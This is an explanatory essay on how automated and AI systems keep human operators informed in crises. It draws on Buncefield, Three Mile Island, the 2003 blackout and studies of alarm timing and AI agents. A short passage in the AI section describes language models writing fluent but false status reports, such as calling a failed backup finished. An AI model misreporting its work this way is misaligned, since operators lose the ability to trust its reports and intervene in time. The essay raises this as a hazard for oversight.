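# How an AI system should keep its human operators informed in a crisis

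## What operators need from an automated system in an emergency

Automated systems do much of the work in power stations, oil depots, aircraft and hospitals. An operator is a person who is responsible for supervising such a system and able to intervene in it. Operators usually follow the physical process through screens, alarms and messages rather than watching it directly, so in an emergency their understanding of events depends on what the system measures and how it reports the results.

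The main difficulty is that an operator who hears nothing from the system can't tell whether the process is safe or the monitor has stopped working.

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the control-room screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. Three alarms depended on that gauge, and none could sound because the reading stayed below their trigger levels. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority, Britain's regulator of major industrial hazards, explains that the supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, so the silence gave them no reason to look. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow and sounded a final alarm, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working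 position. The contractor's staff had left the padlock off, seemingly because they took it for an anti-tamper device.

By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed the vapour cloud and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, and the cloud exploded almost at once, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge had stuck two and a half hours before the first spill, but the control room had no sign during that time that it needed to act.

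### Alarms, misses and silence

An alarm, or alert, is a signal meant to draw an operator's attention to something that may need action. The industrial standard ISA-18.2, quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), adds that the condition must require a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm. A confirmation request prompts a person to check an action the system plans to take, and a status report describes what the system has done, what it can observe and whether it is working.

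Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people and machines pick out signals from noise, sorts the possible outcomes of an alarm system into four:

| | Dangerous event | No dangerous event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

The operator can see whether the system has raised an alarm, but not whether there is a real problem. An alarm at least gives the operator something to investigate. Without one, the operator needs another source of information to tell a missed problem from a correct silence. People who have come to depend on an aid often don't check other sources. When they fail to act because the aid gave no warning, psychologists call it an omission error.

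A silent failure is a breakdown of monitoring that produces no sign, so operators can mistake silence for safety. A working monitor may overlook one event, but a failed monitor misses everything until somebody notices. Suppose, for illustration, that danger arises in one hour out of 100, and that a working monitor misses 2 per cent of dangers and never gives a false alarm. If an hour passes without an alarm, the chance that there was danger in that hour is about 1 in 5,000 if the monitor is certainly working, and 1 in 100 if it has failed. If the operator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the monitor has failed, the chance of danger is about 1 in 840. Replacing the monitor with one that misses nothing when working, but is just as likely to have failed, would improve that only to about 1 in 990, while confirming that the existing monitor works would improve it to about 1 in 5,000.

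### The chain of a warning

A warning passes through six links before it does any good, and any of them can break while the others hold.

1. Measuring. An instrument turns a physical quantity into a signal. The Buncefield gauge broke this link by sticking, which it had done 14 times in a little over three months.
2. Inferring. Software or a person works out from the measurements what is happening. Take a tank with sensors for its level and its outflow but none for its inflow, which a computer calculates from the other two. If the level sensor drifts upward, the screen shows a filling tank and a matching rise in inflow. The picture makes sense and is false.
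3. Deciding to report. A rule settles which conclusions deserve the operator's attention, usually by means of a threshold. A threshold set too far from normal lets real dangers pass. Some designs also impose an attention budget, a limit on how often the system may call on an operator in a given time, and a warning that matters can fall outside it.
4. Delivering. The message has to reach a place where the operator is looking or listening. Buncefield's supervisors had one screen for many tanks, with overlapping windows, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 lay at or near the back of a stack.
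5. Being understood. The supervisors that night also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. A correct warning about a pipeline could still have sent them to the wrong tank.
6. Acting. The screen had a red emergency stop button for the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

Breaks in the inferring link are especially hard to spot from a control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a relevant experiment in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025). In it, Reising and Sanderson had 44 students run a simulated pasteuriser and diagnose faults in both the process and the sensors. The students used one of two kinds of display, with either a full or a minimal set of sensors. They got fewer than half the diagnoses right in every combination except the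 full set of sensors with a graphical display that showed how the quantities related to one another. In the tank example, an inflow sensor would expose the fault because the level would appear to rise while inflow and outflow were equal, which is impossible.

Professional crews do better, though not reliably. In a Norwegian study that the NRC also describes, two nuclear crews at the Halden simulator each worked through five scenarios, four of them with missing or false readings during an accident. The crews noticed the bad readings in most of the scenarios. Typically one member raised a suspicion with the rest, and they checked it against other instruments. When they missed the fault, they were absorbed in their procedures or in another part of the accident. Even when they caught it, doing so slowed them down. Two crews are too few for statistics, but the pattern fits an NRC review of research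 on human cognition, which lists teamwork among the functions that plant operation depends on, along with noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

### The time condition

A warning can pass through every link intact and still arrive too late. For it to be of use, the delays have to satisfy

*measuring + inferring + deciding to report + delivering + operator's response < time before harm*

where the right-hand side runs from the start of the danger to the last moment at which harm is still avoidable. The operator's response includes noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, and also the time the action takes to have an effect. Large valves, for instance, can need several minutes to close.

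Process engineers use a simple formula to estimate how long operators have between an alarm and danger. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level by the rate at which the quantity is changing. A compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C, heating at a steady 4 degrees a minute, would give ten minutes. Real plants do not heat steadily, so they checked their estimates in a simulation of a petrochemical unit. They simulated a compressor heating up after its coolant was cut off, pressure climbing in a column after a valve was shut, and liquid draining from the bottom of the column after the feed stopped. In each case the time from alarm to danger fell well short of the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm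 could not count as an effective layer of protection in these cases; hazards that develop this fast need an automatic shutdown.

Their formula measures time from the alarm level. The international standard they cite measures it from the failure, which is better for judging a whole chain because a slow sensor or cautious software uses up time before any alarm exists. The term "operator response time" is also easy to misread. In *Operator Response Time*, EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the interval between the alarm and the moment when action is required. This is the time available to the operator, which may be much less than the time the operator takes to respond.

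A hypothetical example shows how delays that are each reasonable can together cause a failure. A cooling pump stops at a chemical plant, and operators have 30 minutes to save the vessel it cools.

| Step | Minutes | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature sensor, which reports every 5 minutes, sends its next reading | up to 5 | 5 |
| Software waits for two more abnormal readings, to rule out a glitch | 10 | 15 |
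| The alarm rule waits to see whether the fault clears by itself | 5 | 20 |
| The message passes through the paging system | 2 | 22 |
| The operator notices it, checks other instruments and decides | 6 | 28 |
| The operator starts the backup pump and the vessel begins to cool | 5 | 33 |

The engineer responsible for any one row could defend it, but when the alarm reaches the operator, they have 8 minutes left and need 11. Removing the alarm rule's five-minute wait would cut the total to 28 minutes and leave two minutes to spare, but it would also cause more false alarms.

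A two-minute margin is small because none of these numbers is fixed. An operator who takes nine minutes to decide where a colleague takes six would lose the vessel even after the repair. Risk analysts in the nuclear industry therefore treat the time required and the time available as ranges and estimate the probability that the first will exceed the second, as *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes. For ships and offshore structures, the American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Response Time Analysis for Programmable Electronic Alarm Systems* (2018) addresses whether alarms meet their deadlines in the worst operating conditions, which an average would hide.

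The time left before harm occurs can also shrink. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and the supervisors did not know. If nothing is leaving a tank, space that would take 30 minutes to fill at the lower rate fills in about 18 minutes at the higher one.

### Three ways for a report to be wrong

A report can be wrong about the state of the world, the age of its information, or how much confidence that information deserves. At 04:00 on the morning of the Buncefield accident, the screen was wrong in all three ways. It showed too low a tank level, the reading was 55 minutes old, and it looked as trustworthy as a live one.

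The three errors often occur separately and call for different remedies. The age of information is the time since the operator's newest reading was taken. An old reading may still be correct if nothing has changed, but the operator needs to know its age to judge that. Stated confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the statements prove right. About 80 of every 100 warnings that a well-calibrated system issues at 80 per cent confidence come true. A correct warning can still have claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed. Scolobig (2022) argues that weather warnings should state their level of confidence.

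The NRC has turned these distinctions into design rules for nuclear control rooms. A display should let operators distinguish values a sensor measured directly from values a computer derived from other sensors. It should mark data that failed a validity check differently from data that could not be checked, since a trained operator may still find the unchecked data useful. It should also alert operators when delays slow its updates. Such marking has some support from the Halden crews, who reported less trust in displays that had shown them wrong values than in displays with missing values. The rules are firmer than the evidence for them, since most of the experiments used students and simple simulations, as the NRC acknowledges.

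The NRC also wants a visible sign that the display itself is working, and suggests a running date and time. That would reveal a frozen screen, but it would not have helped at Buncefield, where the screen worked and the gauge had stuck. A heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm, has the same weakness if it shows only that a program is running. Comparing a gauge's reading with independent data is a better way to detect that the gauge has stuck. Later versions of Buncefield's gauging software could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not match the data on filling, and the Competent Authority said this might have alerted the supervisors before the tank overflowed.

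### From control rooms to AI

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task with three conditions: the right information must be available, overseers must be able to detect it, and they must interpret it correctly. They count delay as a problem of availability, because a signal that comes too close to the failure leaves no time to intervene. The same conditions would apply equally to monitoring something without AI, such as a petrol tank.

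The comparison is weaker at the inferring link. A gauge measures one quantity, and engineers can list most of the ways it fails. An AI system that estimates the probability of bleeding from a head scan relies on patterns in data. Gaube and colleagues point out that its signals are probabilistic and can drift over time, and that some problems emerge only across many cases. A single wrong score gives a radiologist no visible sign of failure comparable to a gauge's flat line.

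Systems built on language models also report in free text. Engineers can train operators to respond to a conventional alarm because its meaning is fixed in advance, unlike that of a written paragraph. The urgent fact may not appear until the fourth sentence, or may be missing, and the operator has to read the whole paragraph when time is short.

Free-text status reports can also fail in a way that a simple gauge cannot. A language model generates a status report the same way it generates any other text, so a failed backup can appear in the report as finished, and data can appear as live after the connection has dropped. The operator then has a fluent, specific and false account of whether the monitoring works. Asking the model again may only produce another false account, so the operator has to check a separate source, such as the backup program's own log.

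## Late and indirect information at Three Mile Island, 1979

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later. For more than two hours after that, cooling water escaped through an open valve that the operators believed was closed. The core overheated, and the metal casing failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, though little radiation escaped from the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, confusing procedures, and a control room whose design did not account for accidents.

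### The valve and the light

The water that cools this kind of reactor stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. When the pumps stopped, the water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to bring the pressure down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The control system sent a signal to close it, but the valve stuck open.

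The control panel had an indicator light for this valve, but the light showed only that the controls had signaled the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They mistook a commanded state (the position the controls called for) for a measured state (the position a sensor detects).

A valve's commanded and actual positions agree as long as the equipment works, so an indicator driven by the command can look reliable for years. Suppose a valve sticks once in every 100 closings. A light driven by the command would be right 99 times out of 100 but would miss every failure. A position sensor that was wrong 2 times in 100 would be right slightly less often, but it would detect 98 per cent of the failures.

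The operators had other evidence that the relief valve was open. Its steam left through a drain pipe, and one plant procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. Another called for closing a backup, the block valve, at 130°F (54°C). The pipe reached 285°F (141°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to readings near 200°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the relief valve had closed and attributed the extra heat to steam that had passed through before then.

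At 04:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the structure around the reactor. Soon after, an instrument showed more than six feet of water there, and the operators did not know where the water had come from. They could explain the hot pipe even with the valve closed, and the light seemed to show that it was closed.

They also misjudged how much water the reactor held, because they went by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The level in the tank kept rising. The operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank, so the level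 went on rising while the system as a whole was losing water.

The panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, which together showed that the water was turning to steam. The President's Commission pointed out that no instrument showed this directly, so the operators had to work it out. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps at full flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

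A sensor on the relief valve would probably have helped, since the operators trusted the light and so discounted the other signs, but it might not have been enough. Two other lights on the panel correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed, and the crew took eight minutes to notice. A maintenance tag covered one of these lights, and investigators never learned why the operators missed the other. The delay did little damage in itself, but it added to the confusion.

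In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the level in the pressuriser was rising. They avoided serious consequences because the reactor was at 9 per cent power and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. The company had still not sent out new instructions when the accident happened at Three Mile Island thirteen months later.

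### The alarms and the printer

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised this problem during the design but never resolved it. Craig Faust, an operator, later testified that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave the crew no useful information.

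A computer also printed the alarms, one after another. The President's Commission found that the printer ran more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed, losing valuable information.

The lecture notes in Hanover College's *Three Mile Island* report over 100 alarms in two minutes and a printer that took four seconds per item. The Commission's findings support the number of alarms but describe the period only as "early stages" and "first few minutes", and they give no printing speed, so the following calculation is an illustration rather than a reconstruction. If 100 alarms arrive in two minutes, the printer gets through 30 in that time and leaves 70 waiting. Those take another 280 seconds, so the last alarm is printed 4 minutes and 40 seconds late, even if no more arrive. If the same 100 alarms were spread over five minutes, the last would be only 100 seconds late.

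The opening burst of alarms cannot explain a two-hour delay. At four seconds a line, two hours of printing is 1,800 lines, so alarms must have kept arriving faster than the printer could handle them. If the printer was exactly two hours behind at 08:00, it had spent four hours printing the first two hours of alarms, so they had arrived at 30 a minute when it could print only 15. When messages arrive faster than a channel can carry them, the delay keeps growing until they slow down or somebody discards part of the queue. The same happens when the messages are questions waiting for a person to answer, as in Waymo's queue during the San Francisco blackout of 2025.

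According to NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, an operator at Three Mile Island dumped the alarm logs to clear an hour-long backlog, and almost all the data from a 90-minute period disappeared. Its account is weaker evidence than the official findings, which mention the jam but no deliberate dumping. If the account is true, the operator had a good reason, because hour-old alarms were little help in running the plant. But the crew also needed the order of events to work out what had gone wrong.

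Investigators could later reconstruct much of the accident thanks to a separate data recorder. Babcock & Wilcox had installed it temporarily when the plant started up and never removed it. The regulator did not require plants to have one.

### The age of information

The printer's problem was delay, and the age of information is a way to measure it. At any moment *t*,

*age = t − u*

where *u* is the time at which the newest measurement to have reached the operator was taken. Newer measurements that are still waiting in a queue do not count.

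Suppose a sensor takes a reading every *T* seconds and each reading takes *D* seconds to reach the operator. The latest reading is *D* seconds old when it arrives and *D + T* seconds old just before the next one replaces it, so its average age is *D + T/2*. With a reading every 60 seconds and a delay of 10 seconds, the operator's information is between 10 and 70 seconds old, and 40 seconds old on average. Eliminating the delay would reduce the average to 30 seconds. Taking readings twice as often instead would reduce it to 25.

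The indicator light had a different problem. It responded promptly to the closing signal, but no sensor measured the valve's position, so the operators had no position reading whose age they could calculate. A timestamp is useful only if it belongs to a measurement of what the operator needs to know.

### Why faster updates can be older

Sending updates more often seems an obvious way to keep information fresh. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed in *Real-Time Status* (2012) that it can have the opposite effect when the updates have to queue. In the simplest version of their model, a source sends updates at random moments through a channel that handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. The time each one takes is also random. If the channel can carry *μ* updates a second on average, and the source uses a fraction *ρ* of that capacity, then

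*average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))*

When updates are rare, *1/ρ* is large because the operator waits a long time for the next one. When the channel is nearly full, the last term is large because each update waits a long time in the queue. The age is lowest when the source uses about 53 per cent of the channel's capacity.

The table applies the formula to a channel that takes four seconds on average to send an update. The last column shows the average age if each new update immediately replaces any older one still waiting or being sent, which removes the last term from the formula.

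| Updates sent per minute | Capacity used | Average age, oldest first | Average age, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 34 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 4 | 27% | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 53% | 14 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 22 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | 61 seconds | 8 seconds |

Newest-first delivery makes little difference while the channel is mostly idle, and it can't help if the delay comes from a slow sensor rather than a queue. Interrupting a message to send a newer one can also prevent any message from getting through, for example if each takes four seconds to send and a new one arrives every three. In that case it is better to finish the current message and then send the newest one waiting.

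A new temperature reading replaces the previous one for an operator who needs the current temperature, but a new alarm does not replace earlier alarms, and the first in a series may be the best clue to the cause. A control room could therefore show the current state of every alarm on a screen and store the full sequence separately, so that operators would not have to choose between current information and the history of the accident.

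### AI agents with a report two rounds old

To judge whether a reading still holds, an operator needs to know how old it is and how the situation could have changed since. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the actions) deal with this problem.

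Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. In each of four rounds, an agent could try server A, try server B or wait. Server B could process two jobs every round. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could process six jobs a round. All the agents saw the same report on the servers, which showed their capacity two rounds earlier and gave the time of the observation. In the last two rounds, the report still listed A as having no capacity. Agents that avoided A for that reason were left with B, which could complete only eight of the 16 jobs over all four rounds.

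The researchers compared three sets of instructions. One gave only the basic rules. Another added a 73-word reminder about the report's timestamps and how the servers accepted jobs. The last added a 69-word description of how A could change: it might start unavailable, could recover once to a capacity of six, and would then stay available. The agents were not told when A would recover or instructed to try it.

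Under the basic rules, the agents missed 60.9 per cent of their deadlines in a test that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a short version of the report and a count of the previous round's traffic. The reminder reduced this to 51.6 per cent and the description to 6.8 per cent. A repeat of the test gave similar figures. When the researchers hid the traffic counts, the description still did better than the reminder, by 29 percentage points for Luna and 37 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

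The reminder did little because a timestamp shows how old a reading is, not how likely it is to be out of date. Suppose an agent believes that a failed server recovers with probability *q* in each round. After two rounds, the probability that it is working again is *1 − (1 − q)²*. If *q* is 30 per cent, this is 51 per cent, and the server is worth a try. If the agent assumes that failures are permanent, *q* is zero and the age of the report makes no difference. The description ruled out that assumption. It also gave the capacity A would have after recovering, which made A more attractive, so the possibility of recovery may not explain the whole improvement.

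Timestamps did matter once the agents knew that A could recover. Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first two rounds so that every agent had used only B, then let the agents choose freely in the remaining 12. They also hid the traffic counts. Under the basic rules or the reminder, agents chose A in none of 1,152 decisions. With the description and the short report, they chose it in about 1 per cent. With a longer report that gave each server its own observation time and labelled the figures as delayed, Luna chose A in 58 per cent of its decisions and Haiku in 99 per cent. In a further test, adding separate timestamps to the short report was enough to raise the share choosing A by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku.

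More recent evidence from another source also helped. The traffic counts were only one round old, so they could show that server A had completed a job while the capacity report still listed it as down. Under the basic rules with the longer report, Haiku missed 74 per cent of deadlines without the counts and 20 per cent with them. At Three Mile Island, the drain-pipe temperature could have corrected the indicator light's misleading signal in the same way. But the operators could attribute a hot pipe to an old leak, whereas a completed job left no doubt that the server was working.

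Good news could also cause problems when every agent received it at once. In another scripted test, nine agents with one round left learned that server A had just completed a job. All nine Haiku agents chose A, which had room for six, and left server B unused, although the two servers could have completed eight jobs between them. All five models tested left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving every agent the same number did not produce this gain, because the agents still tended to make the same choice. A warning sent to several operators can create the same problem if it does not make clear who should respond.

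### Blame when results come late

The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency flow less than five minutes into the accident. Radiation alarms gave the first sign of damaged fuel about two hours later. By then the operators had also drained water from the system and shut down all four main cooling pumps. When results take that long to appear, it is hard to tell which decision caused them.

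In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this difficulty in people who took advice from two AI systems. Their analysis covers 26 participants, each of whom played six rounds of a naval battle game. A player had five aircraft to divide between attacking the enemy's carrier and defending their own. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many to use for attack and the other how many for defence. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. A game lasted up to seven minutes, with the final score at the end.

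The timing of the defence mattered most. Players tended to score higher when they held their defenders back and sent them out gradually, but the defensive adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy appeared. The timing of the attack had a smaller effect. Yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, leaving their defence as it was, and were less likely to switch after a good one. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming their attack when their defence had been the main problem. They suggest that players may have felt short of defenders and kept aircraft in reserve.

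The evidence for that interpretation is limited. The main analysis of attack timing includes only pairs of games in which the player kept the same defensive strategy, so it can't show that players preferred to change the attack. A second analysis, which allowed some changes in defence, found a similar pattern. But many players who had sent their defenders out immediately and all together did change strategy after a bad game. The experiment also had no comparison group with faster feedback, so it doesn't establish that the delay caused the mistakes. Players could see a running score throughout the game, so they often knew they were losing before they could tell which decision was responsible.

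## An alarm system that failed without notice in the 2003 North American blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, cutting off an estimated 50 million people. By then, FirstEnergy's control room had received no alarms for almost two hours because the program that produced them had stalled, and for most of that time the operators did not know. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose alarms had come too fast to use, they heard none and believed that their network was in order.

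Operators cannot watch every line and switch on a power grid at once, so they rely on an energy management system. This software collects measurements from substations, displays them, and raises an alarm when a switch changes position or a quantity passes its limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) points out that such a system can also raise an alarm when its own alarm function fails, but FirstEnergy's system did not have this feature.

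### How the alarms stopped

General Electric (GE) had supplied the system, and its engineers needed about eight weeks to find the fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports GE's explanation that a coding error let two programs write to the same block of shared data at once, when one should have waited for the other to finish. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of the two programs. The overlap had to fall within a window of milliseconds, and the engineers reproduced it only by inserting delays into the code while feeding it alarms.

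The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. For example, suppose the shared data is a list in which each entry gives the location of the next. If two programs insert entries at the same moment, one entry may end up pointing back to an earlier one, and a program that tries to read to the end of the list will loop forever. The computer still lists the program as running because it has not crashed, but it never finishes anything.

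Mike Unum, a manager at GE, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without showing this fault, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed software makers for ignoring research on how to build robust systems. Either way, a company that can't rule out such a stall needs a way to detect one.

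New events piled up while the alarm program was stuck on one alarm. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and a backup took over automatically. A backup server protects against broken hardware, but this fault was in the software. The alarm program moved to the backup still stalled, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too.

| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room | Apparently nobody |
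| 14:20–14:25 | Some remote terminals in substations fail | Computer support staff, by automatic page; an operator, by phone |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP) |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails | Computer support staff, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Computer support staff, by automatic page |
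| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects | Nobody in the control rooms |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server, but the alarm program is still stalled | Nobody; the staff think the restart has worked |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects | A tree-trimming crew nearby |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects for good | AEP |
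| 15:42 | An operator tells the support staff that nothing is updating | Some of FirstEnergy's operators |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the failures spread beyond Ohio | |

The automatic pages went to computer support staff, not to the grid's operators. The Task Force found no sign that the support staff told the control room about the server failures, either when they began work or when they finished. They had no formal procedure for doing so, according to a second inquiry by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules. NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (July 2004), adds that the pages would not have revealed the loss of the alarms. They showed only that servers had failed, and the alarms had already been out for 40 minutes when the second server went down.

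The restart at 15:08 was the best chance to discover the stall. Diagnostic software confirmed that the computer and all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was still stuck. The support staff did not ask the operators whether any alarms were coming through. A full test would have exposed the failure less than three minutes after FirstEnergy lost its first major line.

The control room also contained signs of trouble. Screens that normally refreshed in 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. While both servers were down, the paper charts kept scrolling but the pens drew flat lines at the last measured value, and there is no evidence that anyone noticed. One operator's log has an entry timed 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether he wrote it then or added it later.

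The lack of alarms was a sign that the system had failed. NERC noted that on a typical day the operators would have seen scores of routine alarms in the time it took them to suspect a failure. If "scores" means 60 alarms in 90 minutes, and they came at random, the chance of a working system staying silent for 15 minutes would be about 1 in 22,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than that, but a program that timed the gaps could still have flagged a possible failure by 14:30. People are poor at noticing that something routine has stopped, especially when they are busy.

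### Calls that the operators discounted

At 14:32 AEP phoned to ask about the Star–South Canton line, which had briefly disconnected at AEP's end. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this. They discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it. At 15:19 AEP called again to say that equipment at the site had confirmed the event, and a FirstEnergy operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Because FirstEnergy's failed alarm system had shown nothing, AEP decided a minute later to treat its own equipment's correct record as a fluke.

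An operator who trusts the alarms has some reason to doubt an outside report of a line failure when no alarm has sounded. Suppose that such reports are right nine times in ten, and that a working alarm system misses 2 per cent of failures and gives no false alarms. If a report comes in and there is no alarm, the chance that the line really failed is only about 15 per cent. If the operator knows that the alarm system is not working, the chance is 90 per cent. An alarm system that fails silently therefore removes one source of information and also makes the operator less willing to believe the others.

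Even operators who trust their alarms should not ignore every call. On the same assumptions, a second independent report would raise the chance of a real failure from 15 to about 62 per cent, and a third would raise it above 90. AEP's first two calls were not independent, but around 15:35 FirstEnergy also heard from two power stations and from its own control centre in Pennsylvania. The operator at one of the power stations, the Perry nuclear plant, reported a voltage spike and said he knew something was wrong. A minute later the regional coordinator phoned about an overload. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble, but they thought it was on somebody else's network.

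Few of the operators had heard all of this. The Task Force called the lack of information sharing between them the most critical factor in the delay. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, and one worked across the hall from the others. The control room also had no map board, a wall display of the whole network where they might have noticed a lost line.

At 15:42 one of the operators told the support staff that people were calling in with reports of failed lines and "nothing seems to be updating in the event summary". That was 88 minutes after the last alarm, though NERC puts the delay at more than 90. In one passage of the Task Force's report, the support staff inform the operators instead, but a phone transcript quoted elsewhere in the report supports the first version. The two groups then discussed shutting down and restarting the whole system. They decided against it because the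 restart might take a long time and would leave the operators with even less information while the grid was in danger. FirstEnergy did not learn until late that day, on a call with GE, that only a full restart would have restored the alarms.

### The regional coordinator's failed tool

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the regional coordinator for FirstEnergy and many of its neighbours. Its staff should have been able to see what FirstEnergy's operators could not. At first only the alarm function had stalled, so FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP.

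MISO depended on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the voltage and power flow throughout it. In contingency analysis, a second program uses the result to work out which lines would overload if another line or power station failed. The estimator can't reach a good solution if its model includes a line that is out of service, because the measurements will contradict the model.

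The estimator ran into a problem at 12:15, and an analyst turned off its automatic five-minute runs so that he could find the cause. He removed the failed line from the model, and by 13:07 both the estimator and the contingency analysis were giving good results. Then he went to lunch without turning the automatic runs back on, and nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had failed, so the model again included a line that was out of service. An engineer correctly identified the line, but the operators consulted their outage schedule and told him it was working. At about 15:30 they phoned the neighbouring coordinator to check. The contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, the same minute that FirstEnergy lost its third major line.

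MISO's staff faced two different failures. When the estimator could not find a solution, they could see that something was wrong, and the mismatch was good evidence that a line had failed. The missed automatic runs gave no sign and went unnoticed for about 93 minutes, slightly longer than the loss of FirstEnergy's alarms did. A display of the latest result's age would have exposed the missed runs soon after 13:07.

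MISO had other chances to notice the problem. Its own alarms recorded the switches that opened when FirstEnergy's lines failed, but operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the failures. Another monitoring tool got its data on failed lines from a shared database that companies did not have to update in real time, so it still treated Harding–Chamberlin as working after the line failed. NERC concluded that with current data, this tool could have shown the danger as early as 15:10.

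### What the alarm failure did and did not cause

The three main lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them, not because its alarms had failed. When they failed, the lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of the power their emergency ratings allowed. As each one failed, its load moved to the remaining lines. Investigators also considered the Blaster computer worm, which had begun spreading three days earlier, and ruled it out.

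The Task Force calculated that just before 15:05, 51 minutes after the alarms stopped, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. The lack of alarms began to matter when the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, because one more failure could then overload other lines. Under the industry's rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore the safety margin, but its operators did not know that the 30 minutes had begun.

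NERC counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. Its list includes the lack of any means of detecting an alarm failure, the support staff's failure to tell the operators, and the incomplete test after the restart. It also includes the trees, FirstEnergy's failure to run contingency analyses, the lack of an overview display, and the regional coordinators' shortcomings. NERC deliberately left the alarm processor's failure off the list because it held people and organisations responsible for the conditions that let a software fault or a tree do so much damage.

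Operators who knew about the lost lines could have cut off some customers to protect the rest. The Task Force simulated cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. These might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but they would have prevented the later loss of Sammis–Star, which set off the wider blackout. Just before that loss, at 16:06, the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts. The Task Force judged in an earlier version of its findings, *How and Why the Blackout Began*, that by 15:46 it might already have been too late for any cut to work.

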